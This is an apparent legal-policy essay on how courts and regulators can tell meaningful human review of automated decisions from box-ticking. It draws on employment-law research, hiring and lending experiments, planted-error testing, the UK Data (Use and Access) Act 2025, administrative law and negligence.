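In *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015) used the same sample to find out who won. They counted a judge as deferring only if they treated a structure as evidence of fairness without examining whether it worked, or despite strong signs that it didn't. In one case, an appeals court held it against a dismissed worker that he had not used the company's grievance procedure, although the personnel director had told him it would be useless. In another, an employer's policy required a woman to report harassment first to her immediate supervisor, the man she accused. The judge acknowledged this but wrote that "any reasonable policy will do" and found for the employer.

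Employers were much more likely to win when judges deferred in this way, even after the researchers controlled for the type of case, the court and the plaintiff's characteristics. Deference may not explain all of this link, since a judge who has already decided for the employer might mention its policies to round out the opinion. The link was stronger in opinions by liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour plaintiffs, so sympathy with a law's aims does not seem to keep a judge from being swayed by an employer's written policies.

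Courts don't always defer to a company's account of its human review. The Amsterdam judges did not accept Uber's protocols as proof of review, and Judge Drozd did not accept a doctor's sign-off as a decision. In both cases, the judges could hold the company to something specific it had said about its reviewers.

Replacing precise rules with a broad, purposive standard doesn't necessarily prevent box-ticking. The Civil Rights Act was a broad standard, and employers responded to it with manuals. In *Privacy Law's False Promise*, the legal scholar Ari Waldman applies Edelman's theory to privacy law, which also relies heavily on broad duties. Companies respond by appointing privacy officers, writing impact assessments, training staff and keeping audit trails. Any of these could protect people, but Waldman objects that the companies' own compliance professionals and the vendors who sell them software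 often decide what the duties mean, and tend to treat compliance as a way to reduce the company's legal risk.

The same could easily happen with "meaningful" human review. If a regulator tells the bank that its review must be meaningful, the compliance team will write a policy on meaningful review, add a slide about automation bias to the training and ask reviewers to tick a second box confirming that they considered all relevant information. McBarnet and Whelan also doubted that a purposive approach would be easy to sustain, because businesses want certainty and press officials for detailed guidance, which then sets new boundaries. The Dutch authority's questions about human intervention could become such boundaries.

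Waldman's argument is a good reason to distrust documents under any kind of rule, but a weaker reason to prefer precise rules. An enforcer who reads a rule in light of its purpose can at least reject a file that meets every formal requirement, while one who applies a formal rule may have to accept the bank's log.

### Reviewers who cannot find the errors

Box-ticking can conceal different failures. Reviewers may be unable to detect errors, their employer may not let them act on the errors they find, or it may not want them to look for errors at all. All three can produce the same log of approvals, but a court can do much more about some than about others.

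Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that the main problem is people's inability to oversee algorithms well. He surveyed 41 laws, proposals and official documents from around the world. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. Green concludes that none of these approaches is likely to protect people. Nominal involvement is enough to avoid a rule about "solely" automated decisions, and people with real discretion often use it badly. None of the seven policies defined "meaningful" involvement, though California and Colorado have since done so.

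Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often detained defendants whom an algorithm had recommended releasing, and in several studies judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Explanations may not help much. In some experiments, people trusted a wrong recommendation more when it came with an explanation, even one unrelated to how the software worked.

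Green also points out that it is odd for an agency to buy software because it predicts better than the agency's staff, and then ask the same staff to catch the software's mistakes. Judging whether a prediction is good can be harder than making one.

Much of this evidence comes from risk scores and other tools in use before 2022, so it is out of date on the software. The findings about people should last longer, although better software could make the reviewer's job harder. Wilson and colleagues summarise a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which pooled more than a hundred studies and found that, on average, a human and an AI system together performed worse than whichever of them was better alone. The losses came in decision tasks, while creative tasks showed gains. Combining the two reduced accuracy when the AI outperformed the human and improved it when the AI did not.

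That result is consistent with people and AI together doing better than people alone. Suppose the bank's software alone is right about 90% of applications, its loan officers alone about 80%, and the two together 86%. If the bank used to rely on officers, its customers are now better off. But if the law requires reviewers to correct the software, they have made its decisions worse. More tasks will probably resemble this example as AI improves. The experiments predate current models, however, so they can't show how large the loss would be today.

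*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* reports a larger experiment, which tested reviewers on discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, most of whom work at the European Commission's research centre, first asked 528 people in Italy and Germany to add up numbers against the clock and to play a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. These people became the "applicants", and the researchers trained software to predict their performance from their age, education, income and interview score. A second, discriminatory version also used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men.

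In summer 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third worked alone, a third saw recommendations from fair software, and a third from a discriminatory version. The researchers told the last two groups which version they had. Participants' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

| Recommendations | Gender | Nationality |
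|---|---|---|
| None | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| Fair | No clear preference | Bias remained |
| Discriminatory | Favoured men | Favoured Germans |

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair software than the discriminatory one, even though they knew which was which. When the software rated one applicant clearly higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, so they were not simply clicking "approve". That rate of disagreement would have impressed an inspector, but the discriminatory software still turned a preference for women into a preference for men. This is strong evidence against using the override rate to show that review prevents discrimination.

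The experiment paid people for choosing good performers, not for preventing discrimination, and most would have earned more by following the software every time. It therefore shows only how reviewers act when they aren't paid to be fair, though that may be quite realistic.

Hiring experiments at the University of Washington also found that people's decisions mirrored AI bias. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that the bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test designed to detect subconscious bias. That is a useful improvement from a simple measure, but most of the bias remained. The researchers ran the experiments in a laboratory because employers rarely share real hiring data.

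Reinterpreting the law helps least when reviewers can't find errors. If a court rules that a five-second click isn't review, the bank may hire 25 trained people who read every file and still miss most of the mistakes. As the earlier lending example showed, they could add more errors than they remove. The court can still stop the bank from claiming that the law's safeguards don't apply.

Green would require government agencies to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public would have to review and approve the justification before the agency could use the algorithm. This addresses the right failure, which is that reviewers may be unable to do the job. But the justification would be another document, and agencies could learn to write convincing ones unless somebody tested their evidence.

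### Reviewers whose employers stop them from acting

Reviewers who can recognise a mistake may still be unable to do much about it. Suppose the job description gives the bank's reviewer full authority to overturn refusals. Accepting a refusal takes one click, but granting the loan takes 15 minutes, because the reviewer has to write a justification and get a supervisor's approval. If the target is 240 files a day, one override takes up the time for more than seven other files.

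Courts and regulators can directly affect this failure through how they read the rule. On a formal reading, they would probably accept the job description as proof of authority, whereas on a purposive reading they would ask whether somebody in the reviewer's position could realistically change the outcome. An inspector can check this by looking at system permissions, targets and the steps an override requires, without knowing what anyone was thinking. The bank could then fix the problem fairly cheaply by asking reviewers to give reasons for a sample of approvals as well as for overrides, and by leaving overrides out of the target.

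It's harder to deal with an organisation that doesn't want its reviewers to interfere. After their experiment, Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of the professionals. They saw their role as representing their employer's perspective and did not say they were willing to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the company first. They also wanted better guidance on when to override the software and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. Thirteen volunteers are too few to represent a profession, but their answers are unsurprising, since employees usually do what their employer rewards.

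If the bank profits from quick refusals, it has no reason to provide that guidance. A stricter reading of the law affects such a bank only if it changes what the bank expects to pay. The maximum penalty under Local Law 144 is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for one violation that continues for a year. The comptroller's figures suggest that the department noticed at most about one problem in 17 in the audits it reviewed. At that rate, an employer with a defective audit would have faced an expected penalty of about $32,000, assuming the department reviewed its audit and imposed the full-year maximum. An employer that published nothing could not have failed this kind of review. Under such conditions, even a very demanding court definition of human review could change very little.

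One failure can also hide another. A company that doesn't want reviewers to interfere may hire ones who can't detect errors, then blame their lack of skill. An investigator who responds by ordering more training accepts the company's explanation and gives it another certificate to present as evidence of oversight.

### Where review helps

Human review sometimes improves decisions. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses software to help staff decide which reports of child neglect and abuse to investigate. Green cites an evaluation which found that staff overrode many of the software's errors, even though the county requires written justification and a supervisor's approval for overrides. Such requirements therefore do not always prevent people from correcting errors. One likely reason is that staff know what the caller alleged, while the software's score comes from other records. Green contrasts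 this with a study in which algorithmic errors made experts' judgments worse, but the Allegheny result is still good evidence that people can sometimes oversee software.

The meta-analysis supports a similar view, since combining humans with AI improved accuracy when the AI was not already better than the human. Green also reports that people use algorithmic advice better when they must make a preliminary decision before seeing it. The bank could hide the word "Refuse" until the reviewer had entered a provisional answer. This would also make the log more useful, because it would record how often reviewers first disagreed with the software and then changed their answer to match.

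Organisational structures can also be effective. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a review of a book by Edelman, raises the question of when symbolic structures might work. Krieger and colleagues mention one answer from earlier research on employers. Agreements that set goals and timetables for hiring or promoting women and minorities, and held the employer accountable for them, increased the number of women and minority managers, while diversity training and networking programmes had little effect. The agreements seem to have worked because somebody checked the result. A bank could set a similar goal for the share of wrongful refusals that its reviewers catch, though it would need an independent way to identify those refusals.

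Some people would defend even review that is only a formality, because it leaves a record and makes somebody answerable for the decision. The record can help, because a later inspector may catch what the first one missed. The law firm in *Bock* lost partly because its own system had logged a lawyer's four-second review. The comptroller's auditors could find 17 potential problems in New York because employers had published their audits, however poor. But records help only if they contain something revealing, such as the time a reviewer spent on a file, and a bank that expects trouble can stop collecting that information.

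The argument that human review provides somebody to hold accountable is less convincing, because that person may be a scapegoat. Detroit police arrested a Black man after their facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Green accepts that the two officers should have investigated more thoroughly, but holds the chief and the vendors more responsible, because they chose to use the system. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

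## A method for enforcers when the purpose is missing

An enforcer that distrusts a company's paperwork still has to decide whether the company broke the law, sometimes without knowing what the human reviewer was for. No court or regulator has adopted a complete procedure for this. The one below combines methods of interpretation that judges already use, lessons from the European and American cases, and recent proposals for testing human oversight.

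1. Decide what the words require and what they exclude.
2. Collect evidence of the purpose, giving most weight to enacted text, less to drafting papers and least to later guidance.
3. If several purposes remain possible, enforce first what they all need. This will usually be that the reviewer has information, time and authority, and actually assesses the case.
4. Demand anything further only where good evidence supports one particular purpose.
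5. If the reading is new, announce it through guidance or an order before imposing heavy penalties.

Suppose an employer's software screens job applications and recommends 400 rejections a day, and one recruiter reviews them all. The recruiter sees a score and a red or amber label for each applicant, can open the CV and written answers, and can move anyone to the interview stage. The clause invented earlier applies, so a natural person must "review each recommendation of an automated system before it takes effect".

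### Applying the five steps

The word "each" rules out checking only a sample, and "before it takes effect" rules out sending rejections first and reviewing them later. On the better reading of "review", somebody must also consider whether to accept the recommendation, so a recruiter who selects 150 applicants marked red and rejects them with one click has not reviewed them. If the employer's records show this, the employer has broken the rule whatever its purpose. Many cases should end at this point, without the enforcer having to investigate the purpose.

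If the recruiter opens every application, but only briefly, the enforcer has to decide how much examination is enough, and that depends on the rule's purpose. Enacted text is the best evidence of that purpose because legislators voted on it. It includes purpose clauses, neighbouring provisions and the recitals of EU laws, though recitals carry less weight. Drafting papers show what some of the people involved wanted, but others may have voted for the same words for different reasons. Later guidance shows how a regulator reads the rule and what it has told employers to expect. That matters for fairness, but a regulator writing years afterwards has no special knowledge of what legislators wanted.

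Commentary deserves even less weight, because an enforcer could find a confident sentence supporting almost any purpose it favoured. For example, *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) says that Article 22 of the GDPR exists "to keep a human answerable" for life-changing outcomes. That is a reasonable guess, but the European Commission gave other reasons when it drafted the original rule, and the CJEU gave another in *OQ*.

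Suppose the hiring clause appears under the heading "Protection of applicants", and a committee report describes two cases. In one, software confused an applicant with somebody of the same name. In the other, it ranked a nurse near the bottom because of a two-year career gap, which she had spent in cancer treatment. The heading fits almost any purpose. The report supports two, correcting errors and considering individual circumstances, but doesn't mention discrimination or dignity.

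Both purposes require a recruiter who can see information beyond the score, has time to read it, can change the result, and considers doing so. The enforcer can therefore insist on all four without choosing between the purposes. The clause's wording also gives these requirements some support.

This minimum does not fit every purpose. A legislature that only wanted to slow hiring down would not need the recruiter to assess anything, and one that wanted to uncover discrimination might need statistics more than it needs the recruiter to read files. An enforcer should check the minimum against each purpose the evidence supports, and demand less if any of those purposes requires less.

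Further demands need a purpose of their own.

| Further demand | Purpose that would justify it |
|---|---|
| The recruiter must catch a set share of wrong rejections | Correcting errors |
| The recruiter must read applicants' explanations of career gaps | Attending to individual circumstances |
| The employer must compare rejection rates by sex and ethnic group | Preventing discrimination |
| The employer must hear objections and give reasons | Making decisions contestable |

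The nurse's story is decent evidence for requiring the recruiter to read applicants' explanations. Nothing in the committee report supports requiring statistics on ethnic groups, so the enforcer should not read that requirement into this clause, even if the statistics are a good idea. Discrimination law may require them anyway.

The last step is to choose the penalty. An employer that lets software send rejections without human involvement can hardly claim that a penalty came as a surprise, but one whose recruiter spends a minute on each file might. In the second case, the enforcer could publish guidance or order the employer to change its process, and keep heavy fines for employers that ignore the guidance or order.

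The Dutch fine on Uber shows why the facts matter. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that Uber did not provide "adequate human review", but PPC Land reports that there was no human review at all. The meaning of "adequate" matters to the fine only if there was some review. In that case, Uber already had notice from the 2018 European guidelines that a token gesture was not enough. The more detailed Dutch guidance dates from 2025, three years after the conduct ended, and would be a poor basis for such a large penalty.

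Waiting harms applicants, who go on losing jobs while officials consult. On 31 March 2026, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), opened a consultation on its new guidance about automated decisions (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). In mid-November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed this guidance as forthcoming. An order against a single employer could be faster. Heavy penalties can also be slow. PPC Land notes that three earlier Dutch fines on Uber also remain unresolved.

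### Seventy-two seconds per file

A recruiter who reviews 400 rejections in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, or 63 with an hour's break. At 240 words a minute, the recruiter can read 288 words in 72 seconds. A 600-word CV would take two and a half minutes to read, and the recruiter would also need time to consider it.

This arithmetic doesn't prove a breach. If the job requires a nursing licence and the software rejected people who lack one, the recruiter can check that in well under 72 seconds. But if the software scored general suitability, the recruiter cannot have read most of the applications, and the employer should have to explain how anybody assessed them.

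The average can also hide very uneven attention. If the recruiter spends eight minutes on each of 40 amber applicants, the 360 red ones get about 27 seconds each. British employers seem to work this way. According to DLA Piper's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026), the ICO studied more than 30 of them for a report on recruitment. Most believed their software only supported human decisions. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of that report, describes a manager who was trained to review every score but concentrates on "green" candidates and glances at "red" ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager properly considers other candidates for the same job.

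That seems right, because each applicant gets a separate decision. It also means an enforcer should sample the low-scoring applications instead of accepting an average for the whole process.

The enforcer should request four kinds of evidence about the recruiter's work.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of which documents the recruiter opened, when and in what order | That the recruiter never saw a CV or had too little time to read it | That the recruiter thought about a CV that was open |
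| Planted test errors | How often the recruiter catches errors of the kind planted | How the recruiter handles errors nobody thought to plant |
| Written reasons for overrides | That the recruiter could reverse a rejection, and on what facts | Whether the recruiter assessed the rejections left in place |
| Interviews with recruiters | What targets, instructions and worries affect their work | What they did with a particular file |

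Logs are easy to obtain and good at exposing the worst cases, but a high rate of agreement with the software is harder to interpret. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) explains that the ICO was concerned about reviewers who routinely agree with the software and cannot demonstrate that they assessed its output. An enforcer should look for both routine agreement and a lack of evidence that the reviewer assessed the output.

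The enforcer could test whether the recruiter notices errors by adding six fictional applicants a day for ten working days, each plainly qualified but marked for rejection. They would make up 60 of about 4,000 files, few enough that the recruiter probably wouldn't recognise them as fictional. Suppose the recruiter overturns 12 of these rejections, or 20%. Allowing for chance, the recruiter's true rate of catching such errors is probably between 12% and 32%.

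The result means little until the enforcer compares it with how often the recruiter reverses ordinary rejections. A recruiter who also reverses 20% of those is not distinguishing good recommendations from bad ones. If the recruiter reverses only 1% of them, the 12 rescues are good evidence that the recruiter is assessing the files, though poorly, and this may satisfy the common minimum. The enforcer could demand a better rate only under the fourth step, by showing that the rule is meant to correct errors.

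Planted errors also need an agreed right answer. This is easy when a CV lists the required licence and the software misses it, but much harder when people disagree about whether a career gap should count. The enforcer must also remove the fictional applicants before they take interviews from real ones.

Reasons for overrides are most useful alongside reasons for a sample of the rejections the recruiter left in place. An inspector can ask the recruiter to explain those rejections in an interview, with the file open and the manager absent. Recruiters may still invent an explanation and believe it.

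### Checklists and experiments

These four requests combine two approaches to testing human oversight under the AI Act, which Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) compare in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* An auditor with a checklist might ask whether the overseer has had training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. Empirical testing would show whether overseers notice and correct bad outputs. Langer and colleagues think checklists are efficient but may lead auditors to assume that oversight works. Experiments give better evidence, but they require expertise, their results may not apply to another workplace, and they may need repeating after a software update or a change of staff.

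They suggest using experiments where a checklist gives no clear answer. For the hiring tool, an enforcer could first check whether the recruiter can open the CV and reverse a rejection. If the recruiter can't do both, the employer has failed and a test would waste money. If the recruiter can, the employer has shown only that review was possible, so testing with the logs and planted errors is worthwhile.

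Surveys of companies have the same weakness. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites research in which 84% of organisations using AI said they check its outputs and 67% reported significant checking. The employers in the recruitment study would probably have reported checking outputs too.

Langer and colleagues also warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because an organisation can always justify it in hindsight as the best available. This is a good reason to request documents the employer wrote before the investigation began, such as job descriptions, targets and the business case for buying the software.

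A framework from a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, helps to explain why a reviewer misses errors. The framework, set out in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), treats monitoring as a search for warning signs. Overseers must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they must be able to act, and the action must be practical in the circumstances.

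A recruiter who rescues only 12 of 60 planted applicants could be failing at any of these points. The CV may be three clicks away, or a large red label may draw attention away from it. The recruiter may not know that a foreign licence is valid. Reversing a rejection may take ten minutes and annoy the hiring manager. Each problem has a different remedy, and training would solve only the recruiter's lack of knowledge.

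Gaube and colleagues applied their template for documenting oversight to a hiring system and found two official overseers who might each leave responsibility to the other. The employer in the example could easily create the same problem by having two recruiters both review all 400 files. Each would still have 72 seconds per file and may assume the other will catch the mistakes. If they split the files instead, each would have 144 seconds per file.

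Enforcers should be careful about adopting the framework of Gaube and colleagues as a legal standard. They define oversight as an activity meant to reduce risks, and judge it by whether harm becomes less likely and less serious. That definition fits Article 14 of the AI Act, which states a similar aim. But if a rule states no purpose, an enforcer who used the definition would be assuming that the rule is meant to reduce risks, when its purpose is what they need to determine.

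But their template usefully asks organisations to write down why oversight is needed. An employer that wrote "to find good applicants the software missed" could not easily defend a recruiter who never opens a CV. The answer should count only against the employer, though. If it could also limit what the law requires, employers would choose the least demanding purpose they could think of.

### Does this let enforcers legislate?

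When an enforcer finds that the recruiter, who had 27 seconds for a 600-word CV, did not review it, the enforcer is applying the word "review" to the facts, as judges do with every general word. A critic could object that the invented clause mentions neither time nor information, so an enforcer who demands them is writing new law. That objection would be sound if the enforcer announced a three-minute minimum for every file, but it is much weaker against a finding about one recruiter.

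The enforcer has more freedom when it describes the purpose. An enforcer that read the nurse's story as a general concern for human dignity could justify almost any demand. The best protection is to make the enforcer publish which purposes it considered, which it rejected and what evidence it found, so that a court can check the reasoning. American federal courts would check it anyway after *Loper Bright*, and legislators can amend the rule if they dislike the result.

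An enforcer who accepts every click as "review" also chooses to read the word as requiring almost nothing, and has no better evidence that legislators wanted this than an enforcer who requires more.

### Is the common minimum too weak?

The opposite objection is that a recruiter could meet the minimum and still do little good. A recruiter who read every CV and had full authority would pass even if they missed most of the errors. In the European Commission's hiring experiment, discriminatory software swayed professionals who might also have passed.

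The minimum is demanding. Giving each of the 400 rejections five minutes would take more than 33 hours, so the employer would need at least five recruiters instead of one. The employer might prefer to improve the software, reject fewer people automatically or stop claiming that a human reviews the results.

But the objection is largely correct about the quality of review. If legislators wanted reviewers who catch most errors, an enforcer following these steps may not be able to achieve that without better evidence of what they wanted. It can at least publish the results of its planted-error tests. If those tests showed that trained recruiters catch one in five qualified applicants the system rejected, the legislature could decide whether to require more, or whether human review is the wrong safeguard.

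A rule with an unstated purpose is a weak basis for requiring that a human and software together perform better than either would alone, so an enforcer should be especially reluctant to demand it. This is the most demanding of three levels of effectiveness that Gaube and colleagues describe, and people and AI did not achieve it on average in the pooled experiments discussed earlier.

### A purpose clause

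Legislators could avoid most of this by stating the purpose. The hiring clause might continue "so that the reviewer can correct errors and take account of relevant circumstances that the system did not consider". Without relying on a committee report, an enforcer could then require the recruiter to read explanations of career gaps.

A stated purpose is useful only if it is more specific than the one in the AI Act, and legislators should say which aim prevails if two conflict. They may be unable to do either. Manning's account of legislative deals suggests that a vague duty is sometimes the only one that can pass, and that a purpose clause would reopen the argument. Legislators who cannot agree on a purpose could still specify the information, time and authority that the reviewer needs.

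### The UK's statutory test

The UK has put the regulators' test into statute. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. These rules have applied fully since 5 February 2026 and are not retroactive.

An employer whose recruiter fails the test can often still let software reject people. It must tell them about the decision, let them make representations, provide human intervention on request and let them contest the result. Stricter limits apply to sensitive information such as health data. A British employer therefore gains less from token review than an EU employer would, because in the EU a solely automated rejection needs one of Article 22's exceptions. But a British employer that would rather not explain its software still has a reason to claim that a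 human decided. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report from an organisation that works with London's councils, predicts that the duty to explain automated decisions will discourage some bodies from using them.

The Act does not state what human involvement is for, but its wording gives a textualist a good argument that clicking a button is not enough. For the intelligence services, legislators used a different test, under which a decision is "entirely automated" only if the process includes no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence" it. A recruiter with a button has that opportunity. Since legislators accepted a mere opportunity there but required meaningful involvement from everybody else, the ordinary test must require more than clicking a button.

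It is uncertain how much more is required. During the bill's passage, a member of the House of Lords complained that it didn't clearly define meaningful involvement and wanted to extend the safeguards to "predominantly" automated decisions, according to Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill*. Legislators instead gave ministers the power to specify, with Parliament's approval, which cases do or do not count as meaningful involvement. Ministers could use this power to settle whether 27 seconds is enough, but they could also use it to approve a fairly weak form of review.

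Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has since criticised the law more broadly. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), it calls the legal landscape "patchy and confused" and recommends an AI Bill and a new regulator. Crick's *Human rights in the loop* (2026) quotes the committee as writing that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough. The committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach a view that the software has not simply shaped. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

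The recruiter in the example would have difficulty meeting the committee's standard because the red label appears before the CV. The employer could hide the label until the recruiter had formed a view, but this would take far more than 72 seconds per file. The government's deadline has passed and it has made no commitments in reply, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

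### The duty to inquire

Public bodies in the UK also have a duty to address the correct question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. This duty does not depend on any rule about human oversight. It comes from a 1976 dispute over schools in Tameside, where a newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools, which meant selecting pupils before the new school year. Teachers threatened not to cooperate, so the education secretary judged the plan unreasonable and ordered the council to drop it. In the House of Lords, Lord Diplock asked whether the minister had met both parts of the duty. The minister had not established whether the council could select pupils without the teachers' help.

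Samiul Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, applies this duty to officials who rely on AI. (He is not the Huq who wrote *A Right to a Human Decision*.) He argues that when software materially influences a decision, officials should inquire whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as inquiring into the facts of the case. Suppose a council's housing officer reads every file carefully but follows a priority score, and nobody has asked whether the supplier tested the score on disabled applicants. The officer's review might count as meaningful involvement, but the council could still have failed to inquire.

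This approach largely avoids the problem of an unstated purpose. The judge doesn't need to know why the law requires a human, because the statute that gives the council its power also determines what question the officer must answer. For example, if the council must house the people in greatest need, the officer must determine whether the score measures need.

The duty does not, however, help applicants to an ordinary private employer. In a 2014 case about the remains of Richard III, the High Court held that deciding what to ask is mainly up to the public body, and that a court may intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. The legal scholar Paul Craig questions whether this standard is strict enough for AI and suggests closer review where fundamental rights are at risk. Samiul Huq replies that heavy reliance on a system makes information about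 its reliability central to a rational decision, so the existing standard can require more inquiry without changing.

His argument is convincing in theory, but claimants rarely know what an authority asked its supplier, and it is hard to prove that no reasonable authority would have asked no more. Williams, in *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making*, also thinks administrative law must become more nuanced to deal with questions such as how to measure a system's performance.

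### Negligence

A person harmed by bad oversight might instead sue for negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. American courts sometimes use a formula named after Judge Learned Hand, under which a party is negligent if it omits a precaution that would cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent:

*B* < *P* × *L*

Here *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose a hospital's software misses a serious condition in one scan in 5,000, and each miss causes $500,000 of harm. The expected loss is $100 per scan. If an extra human check costs $40 and catches every miss, the hospital is negligent if it omits the check. If the check catches only 20% of misses, it prevents $20 of harm per scan, and omitting it is not negligent. A court using the formula therefore has to ask whether human review works, which is much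 more useful than asking whether somebody was present.

The numbers are hard to find. Htin points out in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that a hospital may buy software because it detects patterns no doctor can see. Checking those patterns by eye is then nearly impossible, and a court might conclude that nobody was careless. Htin also worries that the person at the controls becomes a "liability sponge". After a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, while the company reached a civil settlement with the victim's family.

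Htin would put more of the burden on companies. A deployer that added a human would be negligent unless it designed the work around what people can do, for example by having judges enter their reasoning before they see a risk score. If the software caused harm that nobody could explain, courts would presume its developer was negligent unless the developer proved that it had followed a recognised standard. Both companies would have to monitor the system and report failures.

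The design proposal is stronger because a court can examine the screen and the workload. If developers can defend themselves by proving they followed a standard, the law may reward the same paperwork that has protected employers. A negligence claim would also do little for the 400 rejected applicants, since courts in both countries seldom award damages for carelessness that causes only financial loss.
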